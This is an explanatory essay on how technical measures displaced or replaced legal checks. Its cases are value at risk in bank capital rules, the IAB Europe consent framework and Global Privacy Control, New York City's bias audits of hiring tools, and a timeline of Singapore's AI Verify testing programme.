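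Bob Litzenberger of Goldman Sachs was more worried about what would happen if everyone used value at risk. When markets become volatile, it rises at every firm, and if they all cut the same positions, they drive prices down further. Holton replied that in most markets some firms gain from a fall and others from a rise, so their forced trades should tend to offset each other. The capital rule also reacted slowly, because it used a sixty-day average. But a firm's internal limits could force it to sell at once, and in 2007 many of the largest banks held the same kinds of mortgage securities.

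### What happened in 2007 and 2008

Before the crisis, backtests were generally reassuring. In *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2002), Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien compared the models of six large US banks with their trading results up to 2000. The banks tended to overstate their ordinary risk and had few exceptions. The exceptions that did occur came close together, and some losses were far larger than the estimate.

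The Swiss bank UBS counted 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008, according to its annual reports. Deutsche Bank reported 12 and 35 for the same years. An accurate model should average two and a half exceptions a year and has about a 0.03% chance of reaching ten. The multiplier stopped rising at ten, so further exceptions did not increase UBS's capital requirement. The penalty also came after the losses, when it was hardest for a bank to raise money.

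Some of UBS's positions closely resembled portfolio B. According to its April 2008 shareholder report, traders had bought large amounts of the safest-rated slices of bundled mortgage debt and insured the first few per cent of losses. Based on past prices, this seemed to be enough, so the bank treated the slices as fully hedged, and some internal risk reports showed them as zero or left them out. UBS wrote off about $18.7 billion on the US mortgage market in 2007.

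Defenders of value at risk argue that the banks misused it. The measure was never meant to give the worst possible loss, and the Group of Thirty had recommended stress tests alongside it. The Basel Committee had warned in 1996 that a sudden change in markets could cause a burst of exceptions even in a sound model. Some firms used the figures well. Joe Nocera reported in *Risk Mismanagement*, a 2009 article in the New York Times Magazine, that Goldman Sachs noticed in December 2006 that its mortgage business had lost money ten days in a row and that several indicators, including value at risk, looked wrong. Goldman investigated and reduced its exposure.

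That defence works for J.P. Morgan's technical document but much less well for the capital rule. A manager who uses value at risk as one indicator among several can ignore it when it looks wrong. Once capital requirements depend on it, even a bank that understands the measure has a reason to prefer assets with rare but enormous losses, because they require so little capital.

### The checks that the models replaced

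The 1996 rule is better evidence of displacement than the wallet or the signature software because it removed an existing check. Under the 1988 accord, a bank generally needed capital equal to 8% of a corporate bond's value, however safe the bond looked. The OCC told banks that the market-risk rule would replace that calculation for debt in their trading accounts.

The Committee at first required the capital charge for risks specific to one issuer to be at least half of the standardised amount, because banks had offered little evidence that their models captured the risk of an individual bond defaulting. In September 1997 it removed that floor for banks with approved models, though it kept a surcharge for models that missed default risk. By 2007 a bank could need far less capital for a mortgage security in its trading account than for one held among its loans.

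In 2004 the SEC also let the largest investment banks replace its fixed capital charges with their own models, and it expected the charges to fall by about 40% on average. In the early 1990s its chairman, Richard Breeden, had rejected an international formula because it might have cut US firms' capital requirements by 70% or more, as Holton describes. Five firms joined the 2004 programme, and by the end of September 2008 none of them was still an independent investment bank. The new calculation alone did not cause this, since Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns failed when lenders stopped funding them, and much of the mortgage debt was held by subsidiaries that the old charges had never covered.

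### The repair and the replacement

The Basel Committee revised the rule in July 2009. Banks had to calculate a second, *stressed* value at risk, using data from a year of severe losses such as 2008, and add it to the first. If the bank in the earlier example had a stressed figure three times its normal one, its charge would rise from $95 million to $380 million. The Committee also added a charge for defaults and downgrades over a year. It applied the loan book's charges to most bundled debt in trading accounts, which largely restored the check that the models had replaced.

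In 2016 the Committee replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in the formula for models, as part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. It set the confidence level at 97.5%. For losses that follow a bell curve, the result is almost the same as before, 2.34 standard deviations against 2.33 for value at risk at 99%. The requirement rises only where extreme losses are larger than the bell curve predicts. Banks must base the calculation on a period of stress and assume that some assets would take up to 120 days to sell or hedge.

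Value at risk is still used in backtests, which the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* now applies to individual trading desks. Counting the days when losses pass a threshold, called exceptions, is much easier than checking an average of extreme losses, because only about six days a year fall in the worst 2.5%. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level has to go back to the standardised formula.

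Expected shortfall distinguishes portfolio A from portfolio B only if the model includes the 0.5% chance of disaster. UBS's traders relied on past prices that contained no such loss, and an expected shortfall calculated from those prices would also have been close to zero. The new rule therefore adds a separate charge for risks with too few real transactions to model.

### Adoption in 2026

The Committee first wanted countries to apply the reform by 2019 and later moved the date to 2023. The EU is still rewriting its version. In June 2026 the European Commission announced a three-year delay to see how the United States and Britain would apply the standards, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) describes the June measure as temporary relief and reports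 that it has done little to encourage European banks to use their own models. The permanent changes were not final on 3 December, when *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would probably drop a planned discount on the standardised charge.

Where the reform is already in force, some banks have given up on models for calculating market-risk capital. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose the standardised approach, though they hope their regulators will follow softer American rules. Under that approach, banks calculate this capital with a formula written by regulators, and expected shortfall plays no direct part in it. Risk managers expect even the revised rules to increase the use of models only slightly, and only on certain desks, according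 to Wilkes (2026) in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*.

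## Cookie-consent software and browser opt-out signals

Supervisors could test a bank's risk model against the next day's losses, but nothing that happens later shows whether a website visitor freely agreed to tracking. Since 2009 the EU's ePrivacy Directive has nonetheless required consent before a website stores or reads information, such as a cookie, on someone's device. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In California, by contrast, companies may generally sell an adult's personal data until that person objects.

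In Europe, the advertising industry wrote a standard for recording consent, and a regulator later fined the association that runs it. Academics, publishers and privacy groups created a browser signal for opting out, and California now enforces it.

### From a click to a string

IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, launched its Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) on 25 April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply. More than 70 member companies had worked on it, according to *Explaining consent management platform* (Rijo, 2026).

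Suppose a reader in Ghent opens a newspaper's website. A program called a *consent management platform* shows a banner and should hold back the advertising scripts until the reader answers. The banner takes its list of companies and purposes from a file that IAB Europe publishes every Thursday. In October 2026 the file covered 953 companies and 11 purposes (Rijo, 2026, *Global Vendor List*). For each purpose, a company declares whether it relies on consent or on *legitimate interest*, a GDPR ground that allows some uses of data without consent. The reader can't refuse the three "special purposes", which include security and fraud prevention.

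The platform writes his choices as ones and zeros. If he accepts purposes 1, 3 and 4 (storing information on his device, and two purposes for advertising profiles) and refuses 2, 5 and 6, the first six digits are 101100. This is 44 in binary, which the usual encoding writes as the letter "s". The full record also includes a yes or no for each company, the date, and the version of the list he saw. The platform encodes the record in much the same way to produce a line of characters called the TC String.

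While the page loads, the newspaper auctions the advertising space in under 200 milliseconds and sends the string to the bidders. Each bidder checks its own entry in the string to see whether it may use Marek's data. Bidders can't see the banner, so they don't know whether Marek read all of it or pressed the only button he could find.

No law requires this string, but publishers need one to sell ad space. Since January 2024, Google has required publishers that show its ads in Europe to use a consent platform it has certified. The latest version of the framework requires each new string to list the companies that the banner disclosed. Google warns in *Recent transition to IAB TCF v2.3* (2026) that it may restrict or drop ad requests that don't meet the new version's requirements.

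### What researchers found behind the banners

Because the strings have a public format, outsiders can compare them with what a visitor clicked. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) did this early in the framework's use, in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* They crawled 28,257 European websites, found 1,426 with TCF banners, and tested 560 of those closely. According to Techdirt's *Guess What?* (2019), the 560 sites had .uk, .fr, .it, .be, .ie and .com domains.

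The researchers found 141 websites that registered consent before the visitor chose, 236 that pre-selected options, and 27 that stored consent after the visitor had explicitly refused. Of the 560 websites, 54% had at least one suspected violation. The researchers call the violations "suspected" because only a regulator or court can establish a breach. The EU Court of Justice had already ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not consent.

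Those figures describe the first version of the framework. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) reports that in 2023 another team refused consent on 2,230 TCF websites and found potential violations in the strings of only 1.3%. The studies tested different things, so the figures don't show that violations fell from 54% to 1.3%. A formally correct string can still defeat the visitor's choice. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) cites two studies in which advertisers used legitimate interest to get round refusals on more than 70% of the websites sampled. IAB Europe withdrew that option for profiling and personalisation in version 2.2, released in May 2023.

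The banner's design also affects whether visitors consent. Removing the refusal button from its first screen raises consent by about 23%, according to research cited in *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025). "Pay or okay" sites make visitors either accept tracking or pay for a subscription. They record consent from 99.9% of visitors, although only 0.16% to 7% want tracking, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining consented data*. Even if the lower figures are rough, software errors can't explain a gap that large. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* also cites a study that found the framework on every such paywall it examined. Lawyers can argue about whether consent is freely given when the alternative is paying, but the string contains no information that would help settle the question.

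The framework therefore omits the GDPR's main criterion for consent. There is little sign of displacement, since no evidence suggests that advertisers used to examine the quality of consent and stopped when the strings were introduced. The public format has made it easier for researchers to detect websites that record consent after a user has refused it.

### The Belgian case

The Belgian Data Protection Authority ruled against IAB Europe on 2 February 2022, with the agreement of the other EU authorities concerned. It held that the association was a *joint controller*, meaning it shared legal responsibility for the personal data the framework processed. IAB Europe had presented itself as a small trade body that offered its members a standard. The authority fined it €250,000 and gave it two months to submit a plan for bringing the framework into line with the GDPR.

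IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. On 7 March 2024, that court ruled that a TC String is personal data when someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also found that IAB Europe was a joint controller of users' recorded preferences, even though it didn't hold the strings. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, IAB Europe was not responsible for advertisers' later use of the data unless it also helped determine the purposes or means of that use.

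The Market Court gave its judgment on 14 May 2025. IAB Europe announced that the court had annulled the regulator's decision, while Debusseré and Roex, the complainants' lawyers, insisted that it had not. The regulator's own account, the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), accepts that the court annulled the decision for procedural reasons but points out that it confirmed the infringements and the fine. The extracts that Debusseré and Roex published allow a more exact division:

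| Part of the 2022 decision | What the court did in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| The TC String is personal data | Annulled the finding because the regulator had not shown its evidence, then reached the same conclusion itself |
| The Belgian regulator may lead the case for the EU | Annulled the finding for lack of reasons, then supplied them for the TCF |
| IAB Europe is a joint controller of preferences in the TCF | Upheld |
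| IAB Europe is also a joint controller of data processed entirely within the ad auctions | Annulled on the merits |
| IAB Europe had no legal basis for processing the strings, did not inform users and had inadequate safeguards | Upheld |
| IAB Europe did no impact assessment and appointed no data protection officer | Upheld |
| Fine of €250,000 and order to stop the infringements | Upheld |

The infringements in the table concern how IAB Europe handled the record of consent. A company could correct all of them and still receive a lawful string from a banner that had pressured Marek into clicking. The judgment also applies only to version 2.0 of the framework, which IAB Europe had already replaced.

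The regulator approved IAB Europe's remedial plan in January 2023, but the Market Court annulled the approval in January 2026. According to IAB Europe (2026), the plan required changes beyond the association's share of responsibility, and the regulator decided without hearing its views. The regulator must now decide again, on a narrower basis.

The TCF has remained in use and has gone through two major revisions. In 2022, AdExchanger reported that IAB Europe hoped the decision would allow regulators to approve the TCF as an official GDPR code of conduct, which would have given it some formal legal standing. Even without that approval, Google's requirements give publishers a reason to use it.

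### Why Do Not Track failed

A browser can signal a user's privacy preference to every site, so the user doesn't have to answer a banner on each one. Developers at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, began work on this kind of signal in 2009. *Do Not Track* sent a short request with every page visit, and nearly every major browser eventually offered it.

The signal failed mainly because no law required websites to honour it. The law firm Alston & Bird noted in 2020 that, after years of discussion, the industry still had no agreed standard for it. Companies that profited from tracking had little reason to agree on what "tracking" meant, though a legal duty might have forced them to.

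### Global Privacy Control and the California rule

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave people a right to stop businesses from selling their data, but they had to contact each company separately, and there could be hundreds. State Attorney General Xavier Becerra's 2020 regulations therefore required businesses to treat a signal from a browser or device as a valid opt-out request. No suitable signal was in use yet, and Becerra urged "the technology community" to develop one.

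Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University and Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law were already leading such a project. Their group brought Global Privacy Control (GPC) to a W3C community group in April 2020 and launched it publicly that October. Its listed supporters included Mozilla, DuckDuckGo, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, The New York Times and The Washington Post. In the launch announcement, the group said it aimed to work with Becerra to make the signal legally binding.

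GPC was created after the legal right it serves, but before regulators endorsed it by name. The regulations used the phrase "global privacy control" for any signal of this kind, and W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2024) describes its signal as equivalent to the one in the regulations. The shared name suggests that the programmers designed their tool to fit the rule.

California's first major enforcement case came in August 2022, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Its website let other companies track shoppers, down to the brand of eyeliner or the prenatal vitamins in their baskets, and Sephora received advertising and analytics benefits in return. The California Attorney General treated this exchange as a sale and alleged that Sephora had neither disclosed it nor processed opt-outs sent through browser signals. Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million, honour Global Privacy Control (GPC)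 signals, and report to the attorney general on its efforts (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2022). Because the case settled, no judge ruled on the state's argument.

Most people still had no easy way to send the signal because Chrome, Safari and Edge, which together have more than 90% of the desktop market, did not offer it as a built-in setting. Legislators passed a bill in 2024 to require the setting in browsers and mobile operating systems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that design questions are best "first addressed by developers, rather than by regulators". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 566 (Lowenthal)* (2025) explains that the next bill left out operating systems in response to the veto. Newsom signed that bill in October 2025.

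From 1 January 2027, California requires every browser to include an opt-out setting that a reasonable person can easily find. The text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.136*, doesn't mention Global Privacy Control (GPC), so another signal could satisfy it. Browser makers are not liable if a website ignores the signal. Colorado has gone further. Its attorney general keeps a list of approved signals, and GPC is the only one on it.

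### What the browser signal leaves out

A browser with Global Privacy Control (GPC) turned on adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request. With this line, the user asks the website not to sell their data, share it with third parties, or use it to target advertising on other sites. Any other value counts as no signal, so the browser can use GPC to refuse on the user's behalf but not to consent.

GPC does not restrict a company's own data collection or request deletion, so Sephora could still have recorded a shopper's eyeliner and vitamins for its own use even if the shopper had sent the signal. PPC Land reports academics' concern that this may favour large platforms, which collect plenty of data directly, over smaller competitors. The omission comes mostly from California's opt-out right, which GPC copies closely. The signal leaves the state's other privacy rules, including any limits on collection,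 in place.

By August 2026 more than 385,000 websites had published a small file declaring support for GPC, according to a note by the signal's developers in W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026). The file doesn't show that a website has stopped selling personal data. In a case against the health publisher Healthline, which settled for $1.55 million in 2025, California's investigators opted out in three ways, including GPC, and observed 118 advertising cookies afterwards.

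Aziz and Wilson made the most detailed recent measurement. Between August and November 2025 they crawled 7,896 domains from California, first without opting out and then opting out through GPC and other methods. They compared GPC with two strings that websites use to pass opt-outs to advertisers, both American counterparts of the TC String. With GPC on, 610 of 1,310 websites (47%) recorded the refusal in the older string, and 515 of 1,092 (47%) did so in the newer one. An earlier study had found 15% doing so in the newer string in April 2024.

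Passing the refusal on to advertisers works even less well. In the crawl without an opt-out, 82.7% of advertisers never received either string, so a refusal sent through the strings would probably not have reached them. Some may read GPC on their own servers, which a crawler can't detect. Google, for example, says it receives the signal directly in the states concerned and then limits personalised advertising. Depending on the opt-out method, 57% to 64% of websites loaded fewer *tracking pixels* (invisible images that notify another company of a visit), but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them entirely.

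A March 2026 audit by the firm webXray similarly found that 55% of 7,634 popular websites set advertising cookies despite an active GPC signal. California law restricts the sale and sharing of data rather than cookies, so the audit does not show that 55% of the websites broke the law. Aziz and Wilson face a related problem. A website may still pass data to a contractor that promises not to use it for its own business, and those contracts are private.

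### Why the outcomes differ

The comparison between Do Not Track and GPC is the most informative because browsers sent both signals with each page request and websites could read both easily. GPC is a narrower request, which makes it easier to define, but the largest difference is that California law required businesses to respond to it. Despite the law and several penalties, about half of the websites that Aziz and Wilson tested failed to record the refusal.

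The TCF differs from GPC in who wrote it and who uses it, as well as in its legal position. IAB Europe's board includes representatives of Google and Microsoft, and its members needed a way to continue selling targeted advertising after May 2018. The TCF suited that need by making consent easy to record and pass on. GPC's supporters had interests too. Large newspapers have direct relationships with their readers, which the signal does not affect, and browser companies such as Brave and DuckDuckGo use privacy as a selling point. Some browsers send the signal by default, so, like a bad consent banner, it can record a choice that the user never actively made.

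Who wrote each tool probably explains the mistakes it tolerates more than it explains how the law treated it. California's regulations allowed for a signal that anyone could build, and a single digit was enough to exercise the right to opt out. The GDPR has no rule that a particular string counts as consent, and it requires consent to be freely given, which depends on circumstances the string doesn't record. A privacy group writing the TCF would have had the same difficulty, though it might have designed fairer banners.

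The European Commission proposed a new Article 88b of the GDPR that would make machine-readable privacy signals enforceable, but the Council, which represents the member states, dropped it from its position in June 2026. The European Parliament could still restore it. Even then, Global Privacy Control (GPC) might need changes, because European law requires consent to store cookies whether or not anyone sells the data. When the W3C's technical reviewers approved GPC's design in October 2026, they expressed concern that its close ties to US law might limit its adoption elsewhere.

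## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Like Global Privacy Control, which programmers designed to fit a California rule, the number that New York City uses to audit hiring software began in the law. Four federal agencies published it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination, and programmers copied it into free software in the 2010s. Since July 2023, the city has required employers to publish a closely related number if they use certain programs to screen applicants.

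### A rule of thumb from 1978

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers both deliberate discrimination and neutral-looking requirements that exclude one group more than another and have little to do with the job. Lawyers call the second kind *disparate impact* or *adverse impact*. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test.

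The agencies that enforce the act, led by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), could not investigate every employer with uneven hiring figures. Their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), therefore contain a "four-fifths rule". If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The calculation is:

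impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. That is below 0.8, so the agencies would take a closer look.

The employer could still defend its test by *validating* it, which means showing that it measures something the job requires. One way is to compare applicants' scores with their later performance at work. Employers did not have to validate selection methods that had no adverse impact.

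The Guidelines also recognised that the ratio can mislead. If an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion tries. With twenty applicants, a ratio of 0.6 may be due to chance. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* explained that the rule was a practical way to keep the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies, not a legal definition.

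### How the rule got into software

The computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the four-fifths rule into a formula for data sets in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), Watkins, McKenna and Chen describe how the formula differs from the Guidelines. It defines data with a low ratio as having disparate impact, whereas the Guidelines treat a low ratio as evidence. It also compares one minority with one majority instead of comparing each group with the group that does best, as the Guidelines do.

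The second change can hide a disparity. Suppose 100 white, 100 Asian and 100 Black applicants apply for a job, and the employer selects 60, 60 and 40 of them. A program that compares white applicants with everyone else gets 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 and does not flag a disparity. Under the Guidelines, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67.

Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas, an open-source toolkit with more than 80,000 downloads, gave an audit a "pass" if a group's figure was between 80% and 125% of a reference group's. It applied the same limits to other measures, such as how often a model wrongly flags people. IBM's AI Fairness 360, with more than 175,000 downloads, used the threshold in a tutorial on medical spending. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but the researchers found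 a data scientist who had looked for one there and then borrowed 80% from IBM's toolkit.

The toolkits' documentation shows the link between the Guidelines and the code. Aequitas refers to the "80 percent rule". Audit-AI, a toolkit from the hiring-software company pymetrics, calls 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", although the agencies had expressly said it was not one.

### Whether the code shaped the city's law

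New York's Local Law 144 resembles the toolkits, but that is the only link between them. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection issued detailed rules in 2023. Those rules divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the Guidelines do, whereas Feldman's formula uses the majority's rate. The city also left out the 0.8 threshold that most of the toolkits share.

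The older Guidelines are enough to explain why audit-AI and the city both use the highest group's rate. Pymetrics took the calculation from the Guidelines, and the drafters could read them too. The company's ideas may also have reached the drafters, since it publicly supported the city's bill.

Programmers have since written code to fit the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe ITACA_144, a program from their company, Eticas, that adapts a broader framework for auditing bias to the city's requirements. They say the matters that need attention include the groups covered, the impact ratio and the reliability of the data.

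### What the audit must measure

Local Law 144 covers programs that score, classify or recommend candidates and "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. An employer may use such a program only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the program. The city sets no passing score, so an employer can post an impact ratio of 0.30 and still comply, although a rejected applicant's lawyer may be able to use that figure as evidence.

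The audit must report:

- selection rates and impact ratios for men and women;
- the same figures for each racial and ethnic group;
- the same figures for combinations, such as Hispanic women;
- the number of people the tool assessed whose sex or race is unknown.

If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are men, women are selected at one-ninth the rate of men.

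The rules leave much else to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit may also exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if the published summary discloses the exclusion.

Several properties fall outside the required calculation, though other laws reach them:

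| The audit need not cover | Who might check it otherwise |
|---|---|
| Age | A court, if an older applicant sues for age discrimination |
| Disability | A court, if a disabled applicant sues |
| Accessibility, meaning whether disabled people can use the tool | The employer, when an applicant asks for an accommodation |
| Validity | A court, after a plaintiff has shown a disparate impact |

The 1978 Guidelines already excluded age and disability discrimination (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000). The omission of age is significant. In May 2025, the federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over one of the most widely used hiring platforms, allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue an age-discrimination claim together. An employer could post a complete city audit of such a tool without any figure relevant to their claim.

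### A coin would do well

The most important omission is validity, which is whether a tool predicts who can do the job. A program that ignored every application and picked candidates by coin toss would have no validity. Yet with 10,000 men and 10,000 women, its impact ratio would almost always be above 0.95, so it would look fairer than most real tools. With only 20 men and 20 women, the same program would produce a ratio below 0.8 about 46% of the time by chance.

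Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the lasting question about any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can complete the city's audit without addressing that question.

Local Law 144 does not require employers to validate their hiring tools, but it does not seem to have displaced validation either. Employers had no general duty to publish validity studies before 2023, and the law did not replace the federal rules on defending a test that disproportionately excludes a group. There is no good evidence that employers validated their tools more often before the city required them to report impact ratios.

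### The ratio and the legal test

Watkins and colleagues argue that the ratio is not the legal test of discrimination. The structure of a lawsuit supports them, because the ratio is relevant only to the first of three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that does less harm.

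Even there, it leaves out most of the analysis, including the choice of which population to use for comparison. If women seem scarce among firefighters in Brooklyn, a court might compare their share of those jobs with their share of the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city, whereas a toolkit compares only the people in its data. Courts also give more weight to tests of statistical significance, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. These tests can disagree. For the 50 men and 36 women above, a standard chi-square test gives about 4.6%, and Fisher's exact test gives about 6.4%. Analysts usually call a result significant below 5%, so the employer would fail the first test and pass the second.

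The researchers go too far when they call the ratio "irrelevant" to a finding of disparate impact. They acknowledge that regulators with limited resources use it outside court, and a measure can still be relevant even if judges trust it less than significance tests. Their warning against treating the ratio as a target is more convincing. Feldman's paper included a method for altering data until the ratio passes, and many toolkits offer it. An employer can do something similar by hand. If it rejects five of the 50 men it had selected, the ratio for women rises from 0.72 to 0.80, but no more women are selected. Rejecting those men because of their sex would itself be illegal.

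The best defence of the city's approach is that a simple published number is better than none. Applicants used to have no way to learn how a screening program treated people like them. An auditor can calculate the ratio from just the counts of applicants and outcomes, without the vendor's source code, and a journalist can compare employers' figures. The city also sets no passing score, so it does not certify a tool as fair for reaching 0.8. The law does tell auditors to assess "disparate impact", which encourages the confusion that Watkins and colleagues describe. But if employers publish the number, a low figure gives people a reason to ask for the rest of the evidence, which is how the federal agencies used it in 1978.

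### Few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A company whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it is exempt and need not tell anyone. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for when an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty to publish one.

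Nearly all the audits researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair. But employers choose whether to treat a tool as covered by the law, and an employer whose tool has a bad ratio has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't covered or to stop using it. The published audits may therefore make the market look fairer than it is. The old federal threshold of 0.8 also seems to influence what employers are willing to publish, even though the city left it out of its rules.

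For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed more than a dozen experts and practitioners to study the law from the auditors' side. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and the companies that built the tools. People in the field also disagreed about who qualified as an independent auditor. The researchers concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Interviews can't show how common each problem was, but they help explain why the students found so little.

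Some practitioners have tried to make the audits more uniform. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that auditors use criteria fixed in advance, as financial auditors do, and derives such criteria for Local Law 144. Better criteria would improve the audits that take place but would not affect companies that consider themselves exempt.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller faulted the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews.

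The figures here come from secondary accounts. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (RiskTemplate, 2026) reports that state auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city had found one. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and N'dure puts the failure rate at 75%. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted on the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Edelman found that judges deferred most when they could not observe what the law regulated, but city inspectors often had no document to defer to.

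The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

### Federal agencies abandon the rule

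The federal government is now withdrawing the rule that all these versions are based on. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that employers will choose people by race to avoid liability for unequal results. The five rejected men in the example above show that this incentive is real, but the Guidelines also offered employers a lawful alternative, which was to validate the test.

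The opinion would make validation far less important. Aptitude tests, background checks and other selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and employers would need to show only that a challenged practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Only an arbitrary practice with no plausible connection to the job could create liability, so a hiring program with a plausible rationale but no evidence of accuracy might pass. Executive agencies follow such opinions, but courts can reject them.

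Several agencies have acted on the new policy:

- The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, though it still requires job-related selection methods. The change took effect on 31 July and has limited impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.
- The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.
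- The EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the Guidelines themselves. It projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final vote had been reported by early December.

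If the Guidelines were rescinded, rejected applicants and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote those claims into Title VII in 1991. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that employers would lose a safe harbour, the officially approved method of proving that a test is valid. Courts might still use that method. The Guidelines were never binding law on what counts as discrimination, because the EEOC can issue binding Title VII rules only on procedure, records and reporting.

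Unless their maintainers change them, the toolkits will keep the 80% threshold after the agencies have dropped it. New York's formula will also remain, because the city wrote it into its own rules. But Local Law 144 takes its racial, ethnic and sex categories from the federal regulation on EEO-1 reports, the annual workforce figures that large employers file. The EEOC plans to rescind that reporting requirement too, so the city may soon have to write its own list of categories.

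## Singapore's AI Verify, from toolkit to accredited testers

New York City required employers to audit hiring software but left plenty of room for dispute over who counts as a qualified auditor. Singapore has no general law requiring companies to test their AI systems, but its government has spent four years building tests, and since October 2026 it has had a short list of accredited testers. Most of this work comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital economy, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

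| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | IMDA and the privacy regulator launch AI Verify, a testing toolkit | Voluntary pilot for self-testing |
| June 2023 | The toolkit becomes open source | Free for anyone to use or extend |
| February 2025 | A pilot starts pairing companies with outside testing firms | Voluntary |
| January 2026 | IMDA publishes a Starter Kit for testing chatbots and similar applications | Voluntary guidelines |
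| April 2026 | Singapore promotes an international standard based on this work | Draft |
| May 2026 | The Foundation announces accreditation for testing firms | Voluntary for testers and their customers |
| October 2026 | IMDA publishes a kit for AI agents, and the first five firms gain accreditation | Guidance |

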